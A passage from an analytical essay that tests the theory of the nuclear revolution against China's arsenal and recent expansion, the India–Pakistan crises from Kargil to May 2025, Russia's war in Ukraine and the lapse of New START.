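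When Soviet hard-liners later criticised Gorbachev, they focused overwhelmingly on the break-up of the country and much less on the retreat abroad, according to Brooks and Wohlforth. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, accepted that the Soviet Union was falling behind in electronics and needed access to world markets, but he still joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. A government may take great risks to avoid falling behind in technology if it expects the lag to threaten its hold on power, even if it is sure that nobody will invade.

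## China: decades with a small arsenal, then expansion

China never tried to match American forces, as the Soviet Union did until it could no longer afford to. It tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964, and ten years later it probably had only about 75 warheads and tens of bombs for aircraft. In 1985 it may have had as many as 151 warheads, about half the British or French number, compared with roughly 10,000 American and 6,000 Soviet strategic warheads a few years earlier. Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, collected the estimates for China and asked why its leaders put up with such a vulnerable force for so long.

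China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2019 and has built more than 300 missile silos in its northern deserts. If its leaders once thought a small force made inferiority tolerable, their reasons for changing their minds matter for assessing the nuclear revolution argument.

### Assured retaliation

Chinese leaders decided to build the bomb in 1955 because they believed they had faced nuclear threats during the Korean War and the Taiwan crises. They wanted to be able to resist such threats and did not think this would take many weapons. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) quotes Premier Zhou Enlai as saying in 1957 that the force "should not be large". In 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Both remarks are consistent with Waltz's low estimate of what a minor power needs.

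Fravel and Medeiros call the Chinese approach *assured retaliation*, which means deterring an enemy with a small number of weapons that can survive an attack and then do unacceptable damage. They prefer this term to *minimum deterrence*, which means keeping the fewest weapons that will prevent an attack. The difference is important for understanding the later expansion, because a government committed to assured retaliation may need many more weapons if its enemy gets better at destroying them, and it can build them without changing its doctrine. A third approach, *limited deterrence*, requires forces that can fight at every level of a nuclear war. Fravel and Medeiros found no sign that China had moved towards it, even after the Chinese military began writing detailed nuclear doctrine in the mid-1980s.

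Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, returned to the subject as American missile defences and conventional weapons improved. According to a Belfer Center summary, they forecast that China would expand its arsenal modestly, improve the quality of its forces and leave some ambiguity about its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. They thought a dramatic increase unlikely. They underestimated the size of the expansion, though they may still have been right about its aim.

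### Belief, priorities or lack of means

China may have kept its arsenal small because it accepted the nuclear revolution argument, or because it had no choice. In the 1960s and 1970s the country was poor, and the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966–76, left its army without the experience or expertise to develop a nuclear strategy. Chinese engineers also had great trouble building submarines and the missiles for them.

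China probably could not have had quiet submarines or reliable long-range missiles much sooner, but it had enough fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used to make warheads, for a larger arsenal than it built. Zhang reports that in the 1980s, once the force could strike back at Soviet cities, the government stopped building and stopped producing fissile material.

Fravel and Medeiros attribute China's small arsenal mostly to the beliefs of Mao and his eventual successor, Deng Xiaoping. Both saw nuclear weapons as tools for deterring nuclear attack and resisting coercion, and hardly anyone in the Communist Party or the army was in a position to disagree. Yet neither man seems to have had a view on what credible deterrence required in practice. For decades nobody defined how many weapons had to survive or how much damage was unacceptable. Mao and Deng therefore agreed with Jervis and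 Waltz that a state need not match its rivals, but they paid much less attention to whether their force could survive an attack, which the theory requires.

Chinese specialists worried about that condition more than their leaders did. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2021) analysis, Chinese experts had agreed for decades that the force needed gradual improvement, while the top leaders saw no immediate external threat and had other priorities. The leaders may have kept the arsenal small because they thought an attack unlikely, rather than because of poverty or strategic insight.

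Zhang's account of which countries China was arming against supports this. In 1965 the government approved four types of missile that would eventually reach targets from American bases in South Korea to the continental United States. After fighting on the Soviet border in 1969, the Soviet Union became China's main enemy and Mao opened relations with Washington. In the 1980s China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which by then was nearly an ally. China's tolerance of that gap is therefore weak evidence about whether a state can safely fall behind a hostile rival.

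### Could the old force have struck back?

In the summer of 1969, the Soviet Union openly threatened China's nuclear facilities. China's deterrent was very weak then. Even later, most of its missiles sat in caves, and crews had to roll them out, raise them and slowly fuel them before they could fire. Its bombers stood in the open, and its air defences did not cover the bases. Its only ballistic missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol before a refit in the mid-1990s. The army relied mainly on radio equipment that a first strike could have disabled, and it had no system to warn of incoming missiles.

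The first Chinese missile able to reach Washington, the DF-5, appeared in the early 1980s. China reportedly had only four by the early 1990s and about twenty later in the decade, all in fixed silos. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survived would have been about 34 per cent with four missiles and about 88 per cent with twenty. But these figures assume that each missile's survival is independent of the others', and a single successful attack on the communications network could have left every surviving missile without orders.

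China did not have a secure second-strike capability against the United States, and probably did not have one against the Soviet Union until the 1980s, if then. Neither country attacked it, however. Brodie and Waltz would credit the attacker's doubts, since a Soviet general could not promise to find every missile hidden in a cave. But Moscow also had to consider a long war against a country with an enormous population and army. If war had come, Lieber and Press's warning about small, vulnerable arsenals would have applied to China.

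### From 290 warheads to 620

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 620. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published the same figure in June, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). In its 2025 report, the Pentagon estimated that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and noted that production had slowed, but it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

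Both the count and the projection involve much guesswork. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They think the projection simply extends the growth rate of 2019–2023. The Pentagon has dropped an earlier forecast of about 1,500 warheads by 2035 from its reports since 2023. American intelligence has also overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, several times the number China turned out to have.

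Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile, which includes weapons in storage. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 warheads deployed, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). In peacetime, China keeps most of its warheads apart from their missiles, many of them at a central store in the Qinling mountains. In a study reported by the Washington Times (2026), a military think tank judged such mountain facilities vulnerable to American attack. China would have time to distribute the warheads in a crisis unless the attack came first.

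The largest visible change is in the deserts, where China has been building 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin since March 2020. These are for solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch. China is also adding 30 silos for the older DF-5. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the desert silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. In early 2024, American intelligence officials concluded that corruption had left some silos with lids that would not open properly. China may therefore be able to fire far fewer missiles than its number of silos suggests.

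China has six missile submarines with twelve launch tubes each. They are noisy by American and Russian standards, and the United States and its allies already try to track them. Their newest missile, the JL-3, has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres, enough to reach the north-western United States from northern Chinese waters but not from the South China Sea, where the submarines are based. China also has one type of bomber that carries a nuclear missile, though it lacks intercontinental range.

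### The Pacific test of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues believe that it was a JL-2, the JL-3's predecessor, and that it flew its full range of more than 7,200 kilometres. A Chinese expert quoted in *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (Guo and Liang, 2026) thought the range exceeded 8,000 kilometres. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), this was China's third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and another in 2024.

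*What does China's submarine missile test mean for its nuclear triad expansion?* (Wang, 2026) describes the test as the first known launch from a Chinese submarine since 1982. Kristensen and colleagues list JL-3 tests from 2018 onwards, so the launch was unusual for how openly China conducted it. Beijing gave Australia, Japan and New Zealand advance notice. Zhao Tong of the Carnegie Endowment told Wang that the launch seemed meant more as a strategic signal than as a technical trial.

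The test also gave Chinese leaders a chance to practise something politically difficult for them, giving a submarine crew more independence than the Communist Party has usually allowed. The crew needs that independence because a submarine must carry its warheads with it and stay hidden. *China submarine missile test reveals progress and persistent nuclear challenges*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes Collin Koh, a Singapore security scholar, who expects the leadership examined command and communications as closely as the missile itself. It is still unclear whether Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on ordinary patrols.

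A submarine that could fire after the land-based missiles had been destroyed would be a textbook second-strike weapon. A public launch across the Pacific could strengthen deterrence, since a retaliatory force deters only if the enemy knows it works. It could also serve to intimidate neighbouring countries, and the test alone isn't enough to tell which purpose was intended.

### Fear for the second strike

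Zhang thinks the buildup comes mainly from fear that China's forces would not survive an attack. In his account, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and President Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force. An arsenal built to hit Soviet cities then had to deter a country with more accurate weapons, better sensors and missile defences. If he is right, China expanded its arsenal to meet the same standard against a more capable adversary.

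American policy gave Chinese leaders some reason for this fear. A Brookings (2019) paper notes that even the Obama administration avoided describing the relationship as mutually assured destruction, and that the United States has sought damage-limitation capabilities against China. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* links the American posture to alliances, because Washington threatens to use nuclear weapons first to protect its allies, and the threat is more credible if an American strike might disarm the enemy. These commitments drove American competition with the Soviet Union in the 1970s and may now be driving China's competition with the United States.

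The locations of China's desert silos are known, but a first strike against them would use up many of the attacker's warheads. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos, it would need 640, more than a third of those it has deployed. It could not safely skip the empty silos unless it knew which ones they were. The silo fields are also farther inland than most of China's other long-range missile bases, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

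The size of China's arsenal matters even more when the attacker has missile defences. Suppose an attack destroys 90 per cent of China's silo-based missiles, each missile carries one warhead, and American defences can stop ten of the survivors. China would then need more than 100 of these missiles before the attack for any of their warheads to get through.

| Loaded silos | Missiles that survive | Warheads that arrive |
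|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 320 | 32 | 22 |

On these assumptions, a force five times as large as the old one would still fail to retaliate, while one sixteen times as large could destroy 22 cities. A government that didn't know how good the attack or the defences would be might well want a large margin, and American plans for a bigger missile defence, the Golden Dome, make that margin harder to estimate.

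China could also fire its silo-based missiles before an attack reached them. The Pentagon believes China is preparing to *launch on warning*, and reports that China has satellites to detect incoming missiles and practises the response. Launching on warning would make the silos easier to protect but leave leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the new equipment might simply help China disperse its forces in a crisis.

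Buying weapons to restore a second-strike capability is consistent with the theory of the nuclear revolution. But China's buildup weakens Waltz's claim that even a poor and technically backward state can easily deter a superpower, because China's leaders eventually decided that twenty missiles able to reach the United States were not enough.

Some of what China is building is hard to explain as an effort to preserve its ability to retaliate. The DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and China may have assigned around 100 nuclear warheads to it. The Pentagon thinks China is probably also seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. A country that only wanted to threaten American cities in retaliation would not need the DF-26 or low-yield warheads. China might want them so that it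 could respond in kind to a limited American nuclear strike, or carry out limited nuclear strikes of its own in a war over Taiwan.

### Leverage over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, and the United States might fight to defend it. If China's deterrent were weak, American leaders could hint at nuclear escalation to make up for losses in a conventional war near the Chinese coast. A stronger deterrent would make that hint less believable.

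The American research company NSI (2024) reports that Chinese nuclear strategists have long relied on a strong form of the stability–instability paradox. If so, they might expect a secure arsenal to keep a war over Taiwan conventional. Jervis would have thought them overconfident. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power.

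China's desire for leverage can be consistent with the theory. If China wants to neutralize American nuclear threats, it makes sense to build a secure second-strike force, even if that makes an attack on Taiwan more attractive. But if it expects still more warheads to frighten the United States into abandoning Taiwan, it is pursuing an advantage that is useless according to the theory. Resolve would be hard to judge in either case, because China regards Taiwan as its own territory while the United States would see itself as defending the status quo.

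Zhao Tong describes an aim broader than Taiwan. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises his view that Chinese leaders thought China's perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and that they wanted to undermine America's confidence in its own dominance. Leaders who think this way believe that the size of an arsenal affects how a rival behaves even when neither side can win a war. Jervis disagreed, although he knew that governments might believe it.

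A Carnegie Endowment (2024) study likewise examines whether China still has the limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that a larger force could encourage coercion, but suggest it might also make Chinese leaders less anxious about losing their weapons and so less likely to overreact.

### Status and momentum

In December 2012, weeks after becoming party leader, Xi told the commanders of the missile force that it was a pillar of China's "status as a great power". Kristensen and colleagues include national prestige among several likely motives for the silos. But if prestige were the main motive, we would expect the government to have advertised the silos. It has barely acknowledged them, and foreign researchers found them in satellite images. It has been more open about its missiles, parading several new types through Beijing in September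 2025.

The armed forces and the arms industry may also have pushed for a larger buildup than the leaders would otherwise have wanted. Sites connected with missile production and the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles, have grown by 21 million square feet since early 2020, and the corruption scandals show that some people profited from the programme. But construction continued after Xi removed the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar in 2023 and replaced them with officers from the navy and air force. Since the Rocket Force could not protect its own leaders, it probably did not impose the buildup on the party, though it may have shaped the details.

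If China expanded its arsenal for status or out of momentum, it might have been just as secure with fewer weapons. The expansion counts more heavily against the theory's claim about safety if China had good reason to fear a first strike, because its lag in sensors, accuracy and missile defence would then have begun to threaten its deterrent.

Fear best explains the timing of the buildup and much of the force's size. It also fits China's earlier pause in building once it could hit Soviet cities. It fits the regional nuclear weapons less well, and the different motives could easily have reinforced one another. China's next steps should provide better evidence. If production levels off once a substantial number of missiles would clearly survive an attack, that would suggest China was mainly seeking security, while continued production would point to advantage or status. But American forces will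 keep changing too, and Zhang expects the size of the buildup to depend heavily on what the United States builds.

### Chinese studies of American AI

In The New York Times on 23 November 2026, chief China correspondent Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to Stanciuc, Buckley found military researchers worried that AI would help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

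Several specialists told Buckley that the concern goes beyond these authors. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry. China is also testing AI to help its missiles evade defences, a cheaper response that resembles the Soviet countermeasures against Reagan's missile defence plans.

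More than 100 studies are good evidence that Chinese military researchers take the danger seriously, but they do not show that American AI can find the missiles or that the 90-second figure is realistic. Researchers may emphasise a threat for their own reasons, such as to win funding for a response. American officials probably misjudged Moscow in the 1970s by trusting Soviet military writings too much.

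The studies are even weaker evidence of what Xi and his closest colleagues believe. Zhao Tong notes that many top Chinese officials and experts are uninformed about the government's nuclear strategy. Fravel and Medeiros could use the memoirs and selected military writings of earlier leaders, but even they warned that such sources were scarce. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists report that reliable data on the Rocket Force is increasingly hard to get.

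Recent alarm about AI cannot have caused China's original decision to expand if the reforms of 2015–16 fixed the scale of the buildup and silo construction began in 2020. But it could still affect when China stops. Glaser argues that governments race based on what they expect in ten or twenty years, and missiles that are safe in their tunnels today may not reassure leaders who expect American AI to find them later.

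## Weaker states with nuclear arms: Pakistan, Russia and North Korea

China could afford a larger arsenal when its leaders came to doubt that the old one would survive an attack. Pakistan, Russia and North Korea have much less money than their rivals and cannot expect to catch up. If secure nuclear forces make falling behind tolerable, these governments should be able to accept their rivals' advantages, and the rivals should not dare to threaten the governments' survival.

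*Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2026) lists countries' military spending and its share of GDP. India spent $92.1 billion, or 2.3 per cent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $4 trillion. The same calculation gives about $410 billion for Pakistan, $2.5 trillion for Russia and $31 trillion for the United States.

| Weaker state | Main rival | Rival's economy | Rival's military spending | Warheads (weaker state; rival) |
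|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | India | 10 times as large | 8 times as high | 170; 190 |
| Russia | United States | 12 times as large | 5 times as high | about 4,400; 3,700 |
| North Korea | United States and South Korea | 970 times as large | unknown | several dozen; 3,700 |

The Indian and Pakistani warhead numbers are SIPRI estimates, summarised in Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026). The Russian estimate is from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*. Dollar comparisons overstate the military gaps, because Pakistani and Russian soldiers cost much less than American ones. India must also guard a long border with China, so it cannot use its whole army against Pakistan.

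### How the stability–instability paradox works

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability–instability paradox in 1965. If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a small conventional one. The Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* uses the paradox to explain much of the rivalry between India and Pakistan since Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests.

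Both the weaker and the stronger side can exploit the other's fear of nuclear war. Pakistan can back militants in Kashmir, or seize a little land there, in the hope that India will not dare to invade. India can punish Pakistan with missiles, in the hope that Pakistan will not answer with nuclear weapons. Both governments can be right only if the nuclear risk rises steeply with the size of the attack, so that an invasion might really lead to nuclear war but a missile strike almost certainly would not.

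Suppose India would lose 1,000 units of value in a nuclear war and can choose among several responses to a terrorist attack. The net value of each response is what India hopes to gain from it minus 1,000 times the chance that it leads to nuclear war.

| India's response | Hoped-for gain | Chance of nuclear war | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strikes on militant sites | 5 | 0.2% | 3 |
| Shallow invasion, if Pakistan has only long-range nuclear weapons | 20 | 1% | 10 |
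| Shallow invasion, if Pakistan also has short-range nuclear weapons | 20 | 4% | −20 |
| Invasion meant to break up Pakistan | 50 | 20% | −150 |

In this example, a secure arsenal rules out the largest invasion, but a shallow invasion would still be India's best choice. After 2002 Indian officers developed such a plan, known as Cold Start, in which armoured groups would quickly seize strips of Pakistani territory and stop before they threatened Pakistan's survival. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that can carry a small nuclear warhead to use against advancing troops. Such weapons make a shallow invasion look much riskier. They hardly affect the first row of the table, because India can launch missiles without sending ground forces across the border.

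Short-range nuclear weapons also create a danger because they have to be near the front to be useful. Indian forces might overrun or bomb them there, so Pakistani leaders would be under pressure to let local commanders fire early.

### From Kargil to Balakot

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By the following spring, Pakistani soldiers, some of them posing as militants, had occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India attacked with infantry, artillery and aircraft, losing more than 500 soldiers. Its government ordered the air force not to cross the line, although bombing Pakistani supply routes on the other side would have made the fighting easier. Pakistan withdrew in July under heavy American pressure.

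The 1999 Kargil war fits the stability-instability paradox well. Pakistan started a limited war soon after testing nuclear weapons, and India kept it limited. But neither country had a secure second-strike force at the time, so Brodie's point that an attacker's doubts about escaping retaliation can be enough to deter it may explain India's restraint better than mutual assured destruction does. Pakistan's nuclear weapons also did not help it keep the mountain positions it had seized.

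India has since responded to several attacks it blamed on Pakistan or groups Pakistan supported. South Asian Voices' *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* (2025) reviews India's earlier responses alongside the most recent crisis.

| Year | Attack | India's military response | Where India stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked the parliament in Delhi | Mobilised its army for about ten months | Did not attack |
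| 2008 | Gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai | None | |
| 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri | Ground raids | Just across the Line of Control |
| 2019 | A bomber killed 40 paramilitary troops at Pulwama | An air strike at Balakot, outside Kashmir | After one strike |
| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam | Four days of missile and drone strikes | Did not invade |

In 2019 Pakistan responded to India's air strike on Balakot with an air raid of its own, shot down an Indian jet and soon returned its captured pilot. According to South Asian Voices, India also reportedly deployed a nuclear submarine to deter Pakistan.

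### Four days in May 2025

On 7 May 2025, fifteen days after the Pahalgam attack, India struck nine sites in Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, describes the strikes on two of them, Muridke and Bahawalpur, as the deepest Indian attacks into Pakistani Punjab since the 1971 war. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* calls Punjab the heartland of Pakistan's army and the country's economic and political centre. India chose sites linked to militant groups and avoided military targets, but Pakistan still shot down Indian aircraft, probably several.

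The two sides then attacked each other with drones for two nights, and India hit some of Pakistan's air defence radars. On the night of 9–10 May, India struck at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles, which it had never used against India before. Clary found little visible damage in India after the first day, while satellite images confirmed damage at several Pakistani bases. The fighting ended on 10 May after American diplomats intervened.

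India did much that a cautious reading of nuclear deterrence would not have predicted, but it did not send its army into Pakistan. South of Kashmir, ground forces never exchanged fire across the international border. Even in Kashmir, neither army tried to seize territory permanently. Fewer than 200 people died on both sides combined. No manned aircraft seems to have crossed into the other country's airspace, but Clary attributes this to fear of air defences, so it is not good evidence of nuclear caution.

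The fact that India did not invade is better evidence, although India had other reasons to hold back. It wanted to punish Pakistan, which did not require occupying territory, and an invasion would have been expensive even against a non-nuclear neighbour. The longer history strengthens the case for nuclear deterrence. India and Pakistan fought major wars in 1965 and 1971, and in the second India helped East Pakistan break away to become Bangladesh. India has attempted nothing comparable since 1998, even though its economic lead has grown much larger.

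BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes the peaceful end of past crises to "mutual confidence" that neither side will force the other into a humiliating defeat or a nuclear war. It traces this confidence to a shared fear of nuclear war. Yet both sides escalated in May 2025 despite this fear, and outsiders helped to end the crisis. On 9 May, Vice President JD Vance called Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi after American officials received intelligence that CNN described as alarming. Clary suggests that they may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons, but no one outside the government knows. The next morning, Pakistan drew attention to its National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* describes Pakistan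 as sending "dual signals" during the crisis.

India's strike on the Nur Khan base shows how a conventional attack can come close to being an attack on nuclear forces. The base is in the same military district as the headquarters that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, though more than a kilometre away. Clary found hardly any evidence for a rumour that India had also hit a nuclear storage site. But Pakistani commanders could have believed it, and Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that they feared further attacks on their command systems.

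The crises since 2016 support the paradox, because both governments have kept finding room to fight below the nuclear level. The Wire interprets the muted nuclear threats of May 2025 this way. However, the paradox does not explain why India responded so much more forcefully in 2025 than in 2008, since both countries had nuclear weapons throughout. India may have learned from each crisis that Pakistan would tolerate more than India had feared, and by 2025 it also had better missiles and drones. Clary expects future crises to keep getting more severe. If they do, India may eventually discover Pakistan's limit by crossing it. This is the danger behind Jervis's warning that small conflicts are safer only while they stay small.

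### Has Pakistan learned to live with its lag?

Pakistan relies on aircraft and missiles that move by road, and it has no ballistic missile submarines. India showed in May 2025 that it can hit fixed targets across much of Pakistan with conventional weapons, but finding every mobile launcher would be far harder. If India destroyed 95 per cent of Pakistan's 170 warheads, eight or nine would remain, enough to devastate Delhi and Mumbai. Pakistan's force is less secure than Russia's, but an Indian leader could not count on escaping retaliation.

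Pakistan's leaders have not behaved as though this were enough. They have kept nearly as many warheads as India and built weapons for use on the battlefield. In 2025 they increased military spending by 11 per cent, which SIPRI attributes mostly to new orders for Chinese aircraft and missiles. India also bought more aircraft, spending 50 per cent more on them than it had originally budgeted.

Some of this spending makes sense even if Pakistan is safe from conquest, since its nuclear weapons did not prevent the attacks on its air bases. They also did not stop India from suspending the Indus Waters Treaty, under which the two countries share the basin's rivers, the day after the Pahalgam attack. Pakistan responded a day later that it would consider any attempt to divert the water an act of war. Pakistan also wants to change the status quo in Kashmir, and a state with that aim has more use for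 conventional strength than one that only wants to survive.

### Russia after the Soviet collapse

Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal in 1991, along with an economy that shrank for most of the following decade. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and seven more countries followed in 2004, including the three Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union. Russia objected but did not use force to stop either expansion. In April 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members one day. Russia went to war with Georgia that August, seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

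No one invaded Russia during its weakest years, when Lieber and Press (2006) argued that an American surprise attack might be able to destroy all of its long-range nuclear weapons. Russia has since replaced most of its Soviet missiles and built new missile submarines, and it now has one of the two most secure arsenals in the world.

Russian leaders have still worried about American missile defence. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new weapons as Russia's answer. They included Sarmat, a heavy missile that can approach from unexpected directions; Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres at very high speed; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

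Existing American defences are far too small to make such weapons necessary. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, based in Alaska and California. If a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of a Russian force of 1,550 deployed warheads, 155 would remain. Even if every interceptor hit a different warhead, 111 would get through. A Russian planner could reply that the missiles must be able to overcome whatever defences the United States builds over the next thirty years, which is Glaser's point about uncertainty over the future. But ordinary missiles with decoys would probably be a cheaper solution, as Soviet engineers concluded in the 1980s.

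Russia has also been slow to field its new nuclear weapons. According to Kristensen and Korda, Sarmat is more than eight years late and has failed most of its flight tests, including one in 2025 that badly damaged the launch site. Burevestnik flew a claimed 14,000 kilometres in October 2025 but is probably still years from service. Kristensen and Korda attribute the delays to sanctions, poor industrial performance and competition from conventional weapons needed in Ukraine. If Russian leaders had feared for their ability to retaliate, they would have had good reason to give the nuclear weapons priority.

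### Why Russia fought over Ukraine

According to Waltz, a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons no longer needs a buffer, and the Soviet Union gave up one much larger than Ukraine in 1989. Putin also had a secure arsenal, but he started the largest European war since 1945 to control Ukraine.

In speeches before the invasion, Putin gave a reason for it that partly fits the concerns of Green and of Lieber and Press. He warned that missiles in Ukraine could reach Moscow within minutes, which might allow the United States to kill Russia's leaders before they could order retaliation. But attacking Moscow would not destroy Russia's submarines or mobile launchers. Russia also inherited the Soviet Perimetr system for ordering retaliation if the leadership is dead. NATO already had members about as close to Moscow and had not put nuclear missiles in them.

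Finland joined NATO in 2023 because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, adding about 1,300 kilometres to the alliance's border with Russia. Russia protested but did not attack, and it moved many of its troops from the Finnish border to the war in Ukraine. It would hardly have left that border so exposed if it had expected NATO to invade. The troop movement is stronger evidence than the lack of an attack, because Russia was in no position to start a second war in 2023.

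Putin also had motives that a nuclear deterrent could not satisfy. In a July 2021 essay, he argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that modern Ukraine was largely a Soviet creation. A prosperous, democratic Ukraine might also have made his rule look worse to Russians. Nuclear weapons could not make Ukrainians prefer Russia to the European Union, and Russia had less to offer them as its economy fell further behind the West's. Force may have looked like the only way to keep Ukraine in Russia's sphere of influence.

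Russia's arsenal may have made invading Ukraine more attractive. Bell's argument that nuclear weapons help states pursue goals they already have fits this case well. In a speech quoted by Avey, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face "consequences you have never seen in history". If he expected this threat to keep NATO out, he could plan for a war against Ukraine alone, which he thought Russia would win quickly.

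Defenders of the theory can point out that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons when Russia invaded, having given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s. The theory concerns major war between nuclear powers, and Russia and NATO have avoided one. The invasion is more damaging to the idea that territory and allies lose their value once a state can retaliate with nuclear weapons, because Putin clearly thought Ukraine was worth a great deal. But reasons other than security are enough to explain why he fought, so the invasion doesn't settle whether Russia would have been safe without Ukraine, though the evidence suggests it would have been.

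### Western aid and its limits

The United States and its allies responded with sanctions, weapons, intelligence and money. According to SIPRI, the US Congress gave the Pentagon $127 billion in extra funds for support related to Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, and the Pentagon had paid out $65.1 billion of this by the end of 2025. Congress added nothing to these funds in 2025.

NATO countries did not send troops to fight in Ukraine or aircraft to enforce a no-fly zone there. President Joe Biden said in March 2022 that a direct confrontation between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. The allies also hesitated for months before supplying tanks, fighter aircraft and longer-range missiles. By contrast, NATO bombed Serbia, which had no nuclear weapons, for eleven weeks in 1999 over its repression in Kosovo. NATO had not promised to defend Ukraine, and Western voters might have opposed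 sending troops anyway, but Biden's explanation is strong evidence that Russia's arsenal mattered.

The arsenal was much less useful against Ukraine itself. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region, and in June 2025 drones that Ukraine had smuggled into Russia damaged long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded to both with conventional force. Its leaders may have judged that using a nuclear weapon would bring NATO into the war or lose them Chinese support, and neither attack threatened their survival.

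In 2025 Russia spent 7.5 per cent of its economy on its armed forces, compared with 3.1 per cent in the United States. The military took 20 per cent of government spending, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for Russia. Sanctions raised the price of imported electronics, and the army turned to large numbers of cheap drones in place of more expensive equipment. Russia could have been secure with far less spending, but trying to dominate Ukraine required more. North Korea, an even poorer nuclear-armed state, sent about 15,000 troops to help Russia. SIPRI's summary of its 2026 yearbook lists six armed conflicts between states in 2025. Four of them involved at least one nuclear-armed state, but only the fighting between India and Pakistan had nuclear-armed states on opposite sides.

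### The end of New START

The war also contributed to the end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. New START, in force since February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that Putin suspended Russia's participation in early 2023 and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine before Russia would return to the treaty. Inspections and data exchanges stopped, though American officials found no sign of a large Russian build-up above the limits.

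In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently gave no formal reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited the two countries' strategic weapons. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend the treaty mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's growing arsenal.

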